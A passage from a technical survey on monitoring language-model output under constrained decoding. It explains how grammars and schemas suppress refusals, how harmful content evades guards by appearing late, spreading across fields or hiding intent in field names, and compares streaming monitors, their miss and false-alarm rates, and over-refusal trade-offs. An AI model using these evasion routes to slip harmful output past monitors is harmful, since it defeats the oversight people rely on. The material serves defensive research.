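| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None | 28.4% | 83.1% |
| | Refusals only | 5.4% | 77.4% |
| | CodeShield | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 71.9% | 84.3% |
| | Refusals only | 34.3% | 45.5% |
| | CodeShield | 22.6% | 5.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | None | 54.5% | 66.7% |
| | Refusals only | 9.5% | 46.6% |
| | CodeShield | 4.8% | 7.9% |

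The problem is clearest in the first model. More refusal training made its free responses much safer but hardly changed its safety under the grammar. The other two models improved under the grammar, perhaps because the training also taught them to avoid harmful programs, but they still produced harmful content almost half the time. CodeShield brought that rate below 8% for all three. A language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 87 of 100 samples.

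Zhang and colleagues also tested an adversary that could revise the grammar up to ten times after seeing the model's responses. The share of harmful responses rose in four of the six tests and fell in the other two. They describe the increases as small, although on one set of requests Qwen2.5-7B's share rose from 3.3% to 8.6%. The highest share in any test was 12.6%.

The effect on ordinary programming varied by model. The share of standard exercises solved at the first attempt fell from 68.6% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, rose from 49.3% to 51.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and fell substantially for LLaMA3-8B, from 53.7% to 46.9%. The refusals-only version of LLaMA3-8B scored even lower, at 45.2%, so the harmless code probably didn't cause the drop.

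If the model mistakes legitimate security work for an attack, it will return irrelevant code without explanation. A developer who gets a refusal knows that the model has declined, but one who gets irrelevant code might think the model is incompetent, or might not notice the problem. Standard exercises contain few requests that a model could mistake in this way, so they are unlikely to show how often it happens.

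In some formats, the only harmless answer is a false one. If a resident asks for the first digit of the building's access code and the schema requires a single digit, the assistant can protect the code only by giving an unrelated digit. A developer may reasonably prefer an honest error message. The evidence so far comes from three small models writing code, a task with many harmless alternatives, while a schema with only a few possible outputs may have none.

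### Refusals outside the schema

OpenAI and Anthropic report refusals separately, so a refusal doesn't have to be disguised. OpenAI has done this since it launched Structured Outputs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), training alone brought its new model to 93% on the company's test of complicated schemas, and constrained decoding raised the score to 100%. The same announcement introduced a "refusal" value, separate from the response's normal content. In the sample response, this value contains a one-sentence apology, and there is no JSON object.

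According to OpenAI's current documentation, a refusal "does not necessarily follow the schema you have supplied", and in a streamed response it arrives as a separate kind of event. Another signal marks output that a content filter has interrupted, in which case the JSON may be incomplete.

In Anthropic's API, "the refusal message takes precedence over schema constraints". The developer still pays for the tokens in a refused response, and the response still has status code 200, the web code for success. A program that checks only the status code will therefore treat the refusal as a normal answer and may fail when it tries to read the expected object.

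Both companies have in effect chosen to relax the liveness half of the guarantee. They make explicit exceptions for refusals, filters and token limits, any of which can leave the caller without a complete object. The safety half also has a small exception. Anthropic warns that a value from a fixed list may be capitalized differently from the schema, with no error or special signal.

A separate channel for refusals makes it possible to refuse again. The set of possible responses becomes L plus the refusals in that channel, so the proof that a refusal has probability zero no longer applies. Checking the channel is also more convenient for developers than searching free text for an apology.

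A separate channel for refusals helps only if something decides to refuse and the refusal gets past the mask that enforces the schema. OpenAI explains the mask in its announcement but not how a refusal bypasses it. Anthropic's exception to the schema covers decisions by classifiers, so a refusal that Claude writes itself presumably still has to fit the schema. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested included GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which they ran through OpenAI's own service. The grammar made both less safe, but the study doesn't discuss whether the refusal field was available.

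The exceptions are also features of the provider's service, not of the model. Popular software for running open models also supports constrained decoding, and whoever runs a model on their own computer decides whether it has a separate channel for refusals. The only protection built into such a model is what training has taught it to write within the grammar.

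## Does harmful content escape a monitor by coming late?

A schema affects where forbidden content can appear as well as whether the model can refuse. The caller chooses the order of the fields and can put several harmless ones first, so a check that covers only the opening of the output will miss forbidden content in a later field. A monitor that checks every prefix can still catch that content, provided it judges each prefix correctly and can stop the output.

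### Why an every-prefix monitor catches late violations

The proof uses the definition of safety that Schneider adopted for programs, with each token counting as one step. Let P be a safety property and σ a response that violates it. By definition, σ has at least one bad prefix. Let n be the length of the shortest one. Before releasing each token, the monitor tests whether the response up to and including that token is a bad prefix, and ends the response if it is.

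1. At every position before n, the text so far is not a bad prefix, so the monitor releases the token.
2. At position n, the text is a bad prefix, so the monitor ends the response before anyone receives token n.
3. The n − 1 tokens that the reader has received comply with P. If they violated it, they would contain a bad prefix, and σ would then have one shorter than n.

The monitor also never stops a compliant response, because the response is itself an allowed continuation of each of its prefixes. The argument holds whether n is 12 or 12,000, as long as n is at least 1 so that there is a token to block.

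An opening-only check needs much more from the policy. Compare these two conditions:

- Safety: for every violation σ, there is some i such that σ[..i] is a bad prefix.
- Opening-only: there is some k such that, for every violation σ, σ[..k] is a bad prefix.

Under the safety condition, i can differ between responses and has no upper limit, but an opening-only check has to use the same k for every response. The rule against printing 7391 meets only the safety condition, because any number of harmless tokens can come before the code. A length limit on responses technically supplies a k, but a check that long would read the whole response.

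Engineers sometimes plan for this gap. The translation system in *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) holds back the first 64 characters of each translation and checks them for known pieces of the prompt, which are a sign that the model is repeating its instructions. Those pieces can also appear later, so the system checks the full output at the end and removes the translation from view if that check fails. Removing the text is a reasonable way to handle a bad translation, but it would help little if the text contained an access code that someone had already read.

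### One code and five monitors

Suppose the assistant for the block of flats writes notices with three fields, each four tokens long. For simplicity, each word or digit is one token, and brackets and field names don't count. One notice looks like this:

```json
{"message": "Hello and welcome home", "place": "The north side gate", "note": "7391"}
```

The access code takes up tokens 9 to 12, so the shortest bad prefix is the whole response. The table compares five monitors on this notice and on a version with the code in the first field. The window monitor checks the next token and the two before it. The field monitor runs a separate check on each field, using only that field's text.

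| Monitor | Code in the last field | Code in the first field |
|---|---|---|
| First four tokens only | Misses it | Stops at token 4 |
| Every prefix | Stops at token 12 | Stops at token 4 |
| Three-token window | Misses it | Misses it |
| Each field alone | Stops at token 12 | Stops at token 4 |
| Finished message | Finds it after token 12 | Finds it after token 12 |

Moving the code to the front helps only the opening-only check. The window monitor misses the code in both places because it reads "739" and then "391", and neither is the full code, so lateness can't be the reason. The finished-message monitor finds the code wherever it is, but it can protect the code only if the software withholds the notice until the message is finished and checked.

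Now suppose the digits are spread over the fields:

```json
{"message": "Gate 7 is open", "place": "Floor 3 flat 9", "note": "Bring 1 spare key"}
```

This notice complies with the rule against printing 7391, since the four digits never appear side by side. A stricter rule could forbid the digits 7, 3, 9 and 1 in that order, whatever comes between them. This rule is still a safety property, because later text can't remove a digit. Its automaton has the same four states as before, but any token other than the next digit of the code leaves the state unchanged.

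The automaton moves to "7" at token 2, to "73" at token 6 and to "739" at token 8. At token 10, it has no transition for the 1. Here is how all five monitors do under the stricter rule:

| Monitor | Digits it can put together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First four tokens only | 7 | Misses the code |
| Every prefix | 7, 3, 9 and 1 | Stops at token 10 |
| Three-token window | At most two at a time | Misses the code |
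| Each field alone | 7 in one field, 3 and 9 in another, 1 in the last | Misses the code |
| Finished message | 7, 3, 9 and 1 | Finds the code after token 12 |

The stricter rule also blocks harmless notices, such as one with a phone number that happens to contain the four digits in order.

Three of the monitors miss the assembled code, each for a different reason. The opening-only check ends before most of the digits arrive, so it would need to keep reading. The window monitor reads every digit but discards the 7 long before the 1 arrives, so it can't hold the whole code in memory. The field monitor never receives the text of the other fields, so it would need different input, not more memory.

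### Monitors with limited memory

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, worked out what a monitor can enforce if it keeps only part of the history. A function α maps each history w to whatever the monitor keeps of it. The function must satisfy one condition, for all histories w and w′ and every next step a:

α(w) = α(w′) ⇒ α(wa) = α(w′a)

If a monitor cannot distinguish two histories, it still cannot distinguish them after the same next step is added to both. A policy is then beyond the monitor exactly when it permits two histories that the monitor cannot distinguish, but allows some next step after one and forbids it after the other. The monitor must make the same decision about that step in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong.

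The three-token window is a monitor of this kind. When it judges a token, it has kept only the previous two, so it has "3 9" after both "7 3 9" and "5 3 9". If the next token is 1, it should stop the response in the first case and let it continue in the second, but it can't distinguish the two cases.

The amount of memory matters less than what the monitor stores in it. The window monitor needs about 33 bits to store any two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and it still misses the code. The automaton for the assembled code needs two bits, because it stores only how much of the code has appeared.

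Fong's main example is a monitor that records which events have happened but not their order. Fong proved that such a monitor can enforce strictly fewer policies than one with the full history. On the assistant's notices, it couldn't distinguish 7, 3, 9 from 9, 3, 7, so it would have to either block a harmless "9, 3, 7, 1" or let the forbidden "7, 3, 9, 1" through. The same monitor would be enough if the building forbade the four digits in any order.

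A monitor can enforce some well-known policies by recording which events have happened, without recording their order. Under the Chinese Wall policy, for example, a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open a competitor's, so the monitor needs only a list of the files the consultant has opened.

Fong also proved that a monitor can enforce strictly more policies if it can tell apart all the histories the original could, and some the original couldn't. Widening the window from three tokens to four does this, and lets the monitor catch "7391" when its digits are adjacent. But no fixed window can catch the code every time when its digits are spread out, because any number of tokens can separate them.

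Real guards have much larger windows. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard for prompts, reports that most guard models read 1,024 or 2,048 tokens at a time. If software cuts a longer prompt to that size, an attacker can put the harmful content in the part that gets cut. HaloGuard 1.0 instead divides the prompt into overlapping windows and flags the whole prompt if any window looks unsafe, so moving a short harmful passage to a different position doesn't hide it from the guard. But the guard judges each window independently, so it could still miss a request whose parts look harmless separately and are too far apart to share a window.

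*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a guard that avoids this problem for a fixed list of text patterns. Each rule blocks a response once two patterns have both appeared anywhere in it. The guard keeps the state of an automaton for each pattern from one chunk of text to the next, because re-reading a fixed amount of earlier text would miss any pattern whose beginning and end are further apart than that. Frost proves that the guard makes the same decision on every chunk as it would by rescanning the whole response.

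The two methods agreed in all of the roughly 200,000 cases tested. Keeping the state was faster than repeated scanning when text arrived in small chunks. For a 16,384-character response in 64-character chunks, the median time was 30.2 milliseconds, compared with 96.6 for repeated scanning. With 512-character chunks, repeated scanning was faster, at 12.4 milliseconds compared with 29.4.

One of Frost's examples shows why judging a prefix can be delicate. The rule blocks a response that contains both "color" and "shape" as whole words, and the text arrives in four chunks:

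| Chunk | Effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "color" | Matches for now, because the text ends there | Release |
| "s " | The word is now "colors", so the match disappears | Release |
| "color " | The space makes the match permanent | Release |
| "shape" | Matches for now and completes the pair | Withhold |

The text ending in "shape" is not a bad prefix, because the next letter could have been an "s". The guard still blocks it because it checks only the text received so far. If "shapes" had arrived as a single chunk, the guard would have released it. The guard can therefore stop a response that would have complied, but it never releases a chunk that completes a forbidden pair. Frost limits the claim to the listed patterns, which a paraphrase can avoid.

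Enforcers that store output until it is safe to release can also run out of memory. Shankar, Rollet and colleagues address this problem in *Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement*. Dropping the newest or oldest event doesn't guarantee that the output will comply. Their enforcer drops as few events as possible, chooses ones whose removal leaves the automaton in the same state, and warns the user that something is missing.

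That may be acceptable for requests on a network, but it is risky for prose. The access-code automaton is in the state "none" both before and after the word "not", so an enforcer of this kind could drop that word from "The gate is not open".

### Guards that judge the prompt instead of the response

The proof assumes that the monitor judges each prefix correctly. But a learned guard can receive every token and still base its verdict on almost none of them. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, found this problem in their own guard, which estimates at each token of a response the probability that the text so far is unsafe.

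They traced it to the training data. Of the 144,721 unsafe responses in the first training set, only 2.2% contained any safe text before the harm began. The rest were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well in training by recognising dangerous prompts and making little use of the answers.

Lenin and colleagues tested a guard on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They then trained it further on 106,043 responses designed to target its mistakes. About half of the unsafe responses in this set became harmful partway through.

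A learned guard can therefore have trouble detecting harmful content that comes late in an output, even if it checks every prefix. This happens because its training data included few such examples, which better data can correct.

The training labels also differ from the definition of a bad prefix. Lenin and colleagues mark the "onset" of harm, the first character of the earliest passage that makes a response unsafe, and label every token from there on as unsafe. In the notice that ends with 7391, the onset is the 7 at token 9, but the shortest bad prefix ends with the 1 at token 12. A guard that stopped at the onset would let none of the code through, whereas the exact monitor lets through three digits. But the guard would have to act while the text could still become "7 days", so it would also stop some harmless notices.

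### Why the trace must include the schema

A monitor's accuracy also depends on what it receives besides the response. Suppose the assistant's output schema has one true-or-false field, and the output is "true". The answer is harmless if the field is called "gate_is_open", but it reveals the code's first digit if the field is called "code_starts_with_7". A monitor that receives only the prompt and the value, not the schema, has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them.

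The remedy is to treat the prompt x and the schema s as the start of the trace:

x, s, y₁, y₂, y₃, …

The definition of a bad prefix then applies as before. The caller supplies the schema before the model writes anything, so the monitor doesn't have to wait for it. Leaving the schema out of the monitor's input violates Schneider's requirement that the input be complete.

Formal descriptions of streaming guards tend to leave out the schema. *FreoStream* (2026) defines a guard that takes the user's query, the response so far and the current token as input. Lenin and colleagues define theirs in terms of the prompt and the response. A developer could paste the schema into the prompt that the guard reads, but neither definition requires this.

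A monitor that reads the raw JSON receives the field names, because they are part of the output. Other parts of the schema may never appear in the output, such as field descriptions or the options in a fixed list that the model didn't choose.

Field names can also work as instructions, because the model writes the name before it predicts the value. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) measured this effect on seven open models solving maths problems. The output had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Le renamed the reasoning field from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all the reasoning.

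The instruction could appear in the field name that the grammar enforced, in the description of the schema in the prompt, in both or in neither. Everything else stayed the same. These are the shares of correct answers for two of the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Where the instruction appeared | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 81.27% | 60.50% |
| Field name only | 89.08% | 48.45% |
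| Prompt only | 84.15% | 63.46% |
| Both | 88.10% | 68.46% |

The new field name helped Qwen more than the same words in the prompt did. The field name alone made Llama much worse, but Llama did best when the prompt and the field name matched. On GSM8K, the field name had a statistically clear effect on all seven models: five improved and two got worse. On Math500, the other test set, it had a statistically clear effect on only two models, and both got worse.

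The direction of the effect is hard to predict. For a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, the new name raised the GSM8K score by 6.4 percentage points when the software always picked the most likely token, but lowered it by 13.4 points when the software sampled tokens at random.

Le showed that the wording of a schema can change the content of an answer even when its structure stays the same. A monitor that treats the schema as only formatting may therefore miss part of the request. Le tested fairly small models on maths, with a simple two-field schema, and didn't measure harmful content, so the results don't show how often a field name changes whether a model refuses.

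In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a guard given the prompt and schema together still missed most cases in which the harmful intent was split between them. The guard received both parts, so these misses came from how it classified them.

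## How accurate are monitors that read a response as it is generated?

An every-prefix monitor stops every violation if it judges each prefix correctly. Real streaming monitors estimate whether a response is harmful, sometimes wrongly. The best ones from 2025 and 2026 catch most harmful chat responses early and stop few harmless ones. But their developers tested them on ordinary responses, so the results are only weak evidence of how accurate they would be when a schema constrains the output.

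### From a score to a stop

The streaming content monitor that Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built gives each new token a score,

cᵢ = P(harmful | prompt, t₁…tᵢ)

where t₁ to tᵢ are the tokens of the response so far. A token counts as harmful if its score reaches a threshold θ. The monitor ends the response once k tokens have counted as harmful.

Suppose the bakery's assistant must not describe marzipan under any name, and θ is 0.7 (the scores are invented). In "Cover the cake with almond paste", the word "almond" scores 0.75 and "paste" scores 0.9. In "Scatter almond flakes on top", "almond" again scores 0.75, but "flakes" scores 0.1. With k = 1, the monitor stops both replies at "almond". With k = 2, it stops the first at "paste" and lets the second finish.

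A larger k therefore means fewer false alarms and more misses. As Li, Sheng and colleagues increased k, precision (the share of stopped responses that were harmful) rose from about 84% to 98%. Recall (the share of harmful responses that the monitor stopped) fell from about 99% to 91%. The count never resets, so a long harmless reply has more chances to reach k than a short one.

They trained the monitor on FineHarm, their dataset of about 29,000 prompts and responses with a label for every word. A language model picked out the harmful sentences, and software then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. This rule is crude because it also labels innocent nouns in harmful sentences. The monitor also learned to judge complete responses, with a penalty if it called a response harmful but did not flag any of its tokens. They wanted each token's score to reflect where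 the response was heading.

### Why full-text classifiers misjudge partial text

The simplest way to build a streaming monitor is to take a classifier trained on complete responses and run it again after every token. Li, Sheng and colleagues compared this approach with their own. The scores are macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to harmful and harmless responses:

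| Model size | Full-text classifier on complete responses | Full-text classifier after every token | Streaming content monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 95.7% | 88.8% | 95.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2% | 87.8% | 97.9% |
| 7 billion | 92.8% | 78.6% | 97.5% |

The largest full-text classifier still caught 98.4% of harmful responses when it ran after every token. But even with the most lenient threshold and the highest k in the test, it also stopped 36.8% of harmless responses, compared with 6.7% when it read them whole. The streaming content monitor stopped 2.3% of harmless responses.

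One cause is that a full-text classifier scores any text as if it were complete. The bank chatbot's example of a delivery scam looks like a real scam until the warning appears, and a classifier trained only on complete responses has had no training on text that stops before the warning.

Checking a response repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless text 0.1% of the time and its errors are independent, 200 checks per response will stop 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, of harmless responses. The real increase is smaller because neighbouring prefixes tend to get similar results, but a classifier that checks each response only once avoids it entirely.

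Monitors catch more unsafe responses early when their training data includes partial responses. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one version of their monitor only on complete responses. On WildGuardTest, a public benchmark, that version caught 61.3% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences. Adding partial responses to the training data raised this to 88.7%.

### Reading the model's internal state

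A separate monitoring model has to process text that the chatbot has already processed. It takes less computation to attach a small classifier to the chatbot that reads its hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier of this kind, developed at Alibaba, with 20 million parameters. It keeps a running memory of the response, and learned gates control how much each new token changes that memory.

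Kelp doesn't need word-by-word labels. Its training assumes that a harmful response starts out harmless and then turns harmful. It treats the first ten tokens of every response as harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole response. In between, it penalises changes in the estimated risk, with an extra penalty for decreases. The extra penalty resembles the definition of a bad prefix, which no continuation can repair.

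Without this training, a version of Kelp had an F1 of 0.84 on one text benchmark when only its verdict at the last token counted, but 0.51 when any flagged token could stop the response. With the training, the two scores were 0.85 and 0.83.

Li, Wu and colleagues tested Kelp on responses from the models it was meant to protect, because older datasets mostly contain text from other models. Their benchmark has 268,000 labelled prompts and responses from ten open models. In one comparison, Kelp reduced the share of harmful responses from 16.5% to 2.0%, while SafeDecoding, which affects only the first one or two tokens of a response, reduced it to 14.4%. The methods differ in other ways, but the result fits version 2 of the claim, that protecting only the opening leaves the rest of the response unprotected.

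Another Alibaba monitor, described in *PGuard* (2026), combines hidden states from several layers of the model and weights them differently at each token. One version judges each token's hidden states separately, and others also keep a memory. On eight sets of text responses, adding memory raised the average F1 from 0.795 to as much as 0.860 with the same underlying model. It also made verdicts steadier. On one benchmark, about 93% of the responses that one memory version flagged had 50 consecutive tokens with risk scores above 0.5, compared with 60–69% without memory.

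To save computing power, PGuard can update its memory at every token but produce a score only at every tenth, so up to nine tokens can appear between scores. Its developers consider this acceptable because most risks build up over phrases or passages, but it would protect a short secret poorly. In the notice with the access code at tokens 9 to 12, the check at token 10 would find only "73", and the next check would come at token 20, after the whole code had appeared.

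### Judging whole sentences

A word such as "almond" is hard to judge until the rest of the sentence is generated. SentGuard therefore waits for a chunk ending in a comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. These chunks average about ten tokens. Yu and colleagues call them sentences, though many are only clauses.

The monitor was trained on about 56,000 full and partial conversations. Many of the partial versions of unsafe responses ended just before or just after the first unsafe sentence, so the monitor could learn where the verdict should change. Across five benchmarks, it caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two chunks. It wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe responses at some point.

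Qwen3Guard-Stream, a monitor designed to judge every token, caught 52.8% of unsafe responses on WildGuardTest within two chunks, while SentGuard caught 88.7%. Their false-alarm rates were similar, at 4.0% and 4.5% respectively.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring tokens rather than sentences, because the two monitors had different training data. The test also revealed text to both monitors one chunk at a time, so it didn't measure how often a token-level monitor raises a false alarm mid-sentence. A better test would train one model on one dataset and change only how often it outputs a verdict.

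### Predicting the rest of the response

*FreoStream* keeps token-level checks but stops a response only if two monitors classify it as unsafe. When the first monitor flags a token, the second predicts roughly how the response will continue and reasons about the whole response before classifying it.

In tests with GPT-4o as the chatbot, the prediction step cut the average rate of wrongful refusals from 28.7% to 7.2% on four sets of sensitive but harmless requests. The average success rate of jailbreaks rose from 12.0% to 12.5%. This rise is unsurprising, because the second monitor can only cancel the first monitor's alarms and cannot catch anything the first one missed. The chatbot also keeps writing while the second monitor works, so a harmful response can get longer before the system stops it.

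PGuard's developers tried a similar arrangement, with a larger guard reviewing only the responses that PGuard flagged. PGuard flagged 0.215% of responses to a set of ordinary requests. The review made the system more precise, but it still couldn't catch responses that PGuard missed.

### Comparing the results

Here are some of the main figures for the five monitors:

| Monitor | Accuracy | Text produced before a stop | False alarms | Added delay |
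|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming content monitor, 7B | Macro F1 of 97.5% | 18% on average | 2.3% of harmless responses | No figure |
| Kelp | F1 of 83% and 92% on two text benchmarks | No figure | No separate figure | 0.42 milliseconds per token |
| SentGuard | Catches 90.5% within two chunks | 5–27%, depending on the benchmark | 7.4% of safe responses | 36 milliseconds per response at most speeds |
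| FreoStream | 12.5% of jailbreaks succeed | No figure | 7.2% of sensitive but harmless requests | Small, shown only in a chart |
| PGuard, with memory | Average F1 of 86% | Under 10% for 86% of detected cases | About 2.5% of ordinary responses | At most about 3.6% slower |

SentGuard's delay was estimated from simulated responses. Each check runs while the chatbot writes the next chunk, so the user usually waits only for the last check.

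The rows can't be ranked because each team used its own tests and its own definition of a false alarm. A monitor's score on its creators' dataset is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. When PGuard's developers tested the streaming content monitor, it scored 0.973 on FineHarm, which the monitor's creators built, but averaged 0.782 across eight benchmarks. It also wrongly stopped 9.1% of responses in a collection of real conversations.

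### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which a language model uses to generate training examples. One classifier reads the user's input, and another reads the output as it appears and estimates at each token whether the complete response will be harmful.

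Anthropic paid people to attack an early version. In an estimated 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In automated tests of a later version, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computation rose by 23.7%.

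The original output classifier read the response without the conversation before it. In its successor, Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026), an "exchange classifier" reads both, which helps when an answer looks harmless on its own. To reduce computation, small probes of the model's internal state screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges. Anthropic reports that the complete system uses about a fortieth of the computing power of its baseline exchange classifier and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. More than 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak.

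These tests are stronger than a fixed benchmark because the attackers could adapt to the defence. But they covered only a narrow range of very dangerous topics, so the refusal rates don't measure how many requests would be refused if the defence had to cover every kind of harmful content.

### Harm that begins late, and output with a schema

The main results for the five research monitors don't show how accuracy changes with the point at which harm begins. Early detection rates don't show this either. Suppose two responses have 200 tokens each, one harmful from the first token and the other from token 151. If a monitor stops both at token 20, both count as detections in the first 10% of the text. But the first stop came after 19 harmful tokens, and the second came 131 tokens before any harm, so the monitor was probably reacting to the prompt. The HaloGuard 2.0 paper reports this behavior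 in its own guard.

FineHarm and SentGuard's dataset both mark where the harmful text is, so researchers could measure how far a response continues after the harmful text starts before a monitor stops it. They could then compare responses that turn harmful early with ones that turn harmful late.

None of the tests reported for these five monitors imposes a schema either. The closest test uses disguised requests involving equations and code, but no grammar constrains the output. FreoStream let 2.3% of jailbreaks through in that test with GPT-4o.

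Several design choices that make sense for prose could cause trouble with a schema:

- **Counting harmful tokens.** The streaming content monitor worked best with k = 4. If a grammar allows only "Marzipan" or "Icing", the response may end before four tokens have appeared.
- **Assuming a harmless start.** Kelp's training treats the first ten tokens as harmless, but a short structured answer may contain nothing else.
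- **Splitting at punctuation.** When Yu and colleagues prepared partial responses for training, their software ignored any text after the last punctuation mark. In the notice with three fields, that would be the last field, which contains the access code. In use, SentGuard also checks the response when it ends, but it would have had little practice with such endings.

These are predictions from the designs, and nobody has measured the effects. Retraining on structured output might fix all three.

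### The lowest possible false-alarm rate

Every monitor has to trade misses against false alarms. A theorem by Ray gives the best possible trade for a fixed amount of information. It applies a classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to a monitor that either blocks or allows a proposed action. The best rule depends on the likelihood ratio,

P(evidence | the action breaks the rule) / P(evidence | the action complies)

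and blocks the actions with the highest ratios first.

Take the rule against describing marzipan, and treat each sentence as an action. Suppose the monitor can tell only whether a sentence mentions almond paste, mentions almonds but not almond paste, or mentions neither. Here are invented figures for 1,000 sentences that break the rule and 1,000 that comply:

| What the monitor sees | Break the rule | Comply | Likelihood ratio |
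|---|---|---|---|
| Almond paste | 700 | 50 | 14 |
| Almonds only | 250 | 150 | 1.67 |
| Neither | 50 | 800 | 0.06 |

If the bakery accepts a miss rate of 10%, the monitor has to block 900 of the violations. It should block everything in the first row, which catches 700, and a random 80% of the second row, which catches 200 more. It will also block 50 + 120 = 170 harmless sentences, a false-block rate of 17%.

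No other rule can do better with the same information. For each violation caught, the monitor blocks about 0.07 harmless sentences in the first row, 0.6 in the second and 16 in the third, so working down the table reaches 900 with the fewest harmless sentences blocked. Catching every violation would require blocking all 2,000 sentences.

Combining the same evidence more cleverly can't overcome this limit, but adding evidence might. For example, a monitor that receives only the value "true" can't distinguish "gate_is_open" from "code_starts_with_7", so catching 90% of the violations means blocking 90% of the harmless answers. If it also receives the field name, it can catch the violations without blocking the harmless answers.

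In practice, developers have to estimate the probabilities from examples, which leads monitors to block more harmless text. Ray tested 23 judges, most of them language models, on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations. With a threshold meant to limit its miss rate to 10%, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed only 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. With a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything because the sample was so small. Ray used half of the examples at a time to set the threshold, and even if a judge caught all 18 violations in its half, the method could only guarantee a miss rate of at most 1/19, or about 5.3%.

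Attackers can also change the text that the judges read. In that test, adding a 16-token note to it raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges.

### When blocking changes what happens next

The theorem assumes that blocking one action doesn't affect the next. Ray proves that without this assumption, a monitor's error rates, together with records of the system running unmonitored, may not be enough to determine the best trade-off.

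The proof compares two systems that each take two actions. In both, the first action is a violation 20% of the time (the percentages here are invented), and if the monitor allows it, the second is always harmless. The monitor gives every action the same score, so it can't tell the actions apart. The systems differ only after the monitor blocks the first action. System A then does nothing harmful, while system B tries something new that is a violation half the time.

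To let no violation through, the monitor must always block the first action, which is harmless 80% of the time. With system A, it doesn't need to block anything else, so it blocks an average of 0.8 harmless actions. With system B, it must block the second action too, which raises the average to 1.3. Without a monitor, the two systems behave identically, so no amount of unmonitored data could distinguish them.

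Ray also saw this kind of feedback in an experiment with an AI agent that used tools. In 389 pairs of runs, each pair having one run with a monitor and one without, one monitor prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 other attacks succeeded only when it was running. A stricter monitor prevented 34 attacks, while 5 others succeeded only when it was running. In a larger test, it cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of runs, but it blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

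Ray's results are about agents, but the same problem can arise with chatbots. Once a monitor permanently ends a response, the model can't adapt its output, but the caller can still reword the request or submit a different schema. A monitor's error rate on single responses therefore doesn't show how often someone who keeps trying will succeed.

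## What do holding back text and checking the schema add?

A monitor that can only stop a response can't take back what the reader has already seen. Providers can also hold text back until a monitor has judged it, and they can inspect the caller's schema before the model writes anything. Holding text back lets providers enforce rules that no execution monitor can. Inspecting the schema takes fewer resources, but providers learn much less from it.

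### Monitors that edit

In *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), Bauer, Ligatti and Walker asked what a monitor could enforce if it could change a program's actions instead of just ending the run. An insertion automaton can add actions, a suppression automaton can drop them, and an edit automaton can do both.

Their main example is a market that sells apples. Customers can take apples, pay for them or browse, and must pay for whatever they take. The run "take" breaks this policy but the longer run "take, pay" satisfies it, so the policy is not a safety property. As with Schneider's online seller, an execution monitor can't enforce it without turning away honest customers.

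The edit automaton holds the first half of each sale until the second half arrives. Here is one customer's visit:

| Customer's action | What the automaton lets happen | What it is holding |
|---|---|---|
| Browse | Browse | Nothing |
| Take 2 apples | Nothing | Take 2 |
| Pay for 2 apples | Take 2, pay for 2 | Nothing |
| Take 1 apple | Nothing | Take 1 |
| Browse | A warning | Nothing |

In the third row, the automaton releases the whole sale at once. In the last row, the customer has walked away without paying, so the automaton discards the held action and issues a warning. No apple leaves the market without being paid for. Databases handle transactions similarly, making a group of changes take effect together or not at all.

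### Sound and transparent monitors

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), judge such monitors by soundness and transparency too. A monitor that edits is sound if its output always complies with the policy. It is transparent if a run that already complies comes out with its meaning unchanged. For a policy P, an input σ and an output τ, the two requirements are

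P(τ), and P(σ) ⇒ σ ≅ τ

where ≅ means "equivalent", in a sense that the designer chooses. The choice matters for the apple market. If a customer pays first and then takes the apples, the automaton outputs the taking first. It is therefore transparent only if the market treats the two orders as equivalent.

Even under the strictest choice, which requires identical output, an edit automaton can enforce any policy on finite runs, provided that the empty run complies and an algorithm can decide whether a given run complies. The automaton holds actions back while the run so far breaks the policy, and releases them all as soon as the run complies. If the run never complies again, the automaton never releases the held actions.

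Ligatti and colleagues prove a similar result for programs that can run forever. It covers what they call renewal properties, which allow an endless run exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes comply. "The program must eventually perform an audit" is a renewal property, but "the program must eventually stop" isn't, because every prefix of an endless run complies while the run doesn't. Language model responses are finite, so the restriction to renewal properties doesn't affect them.

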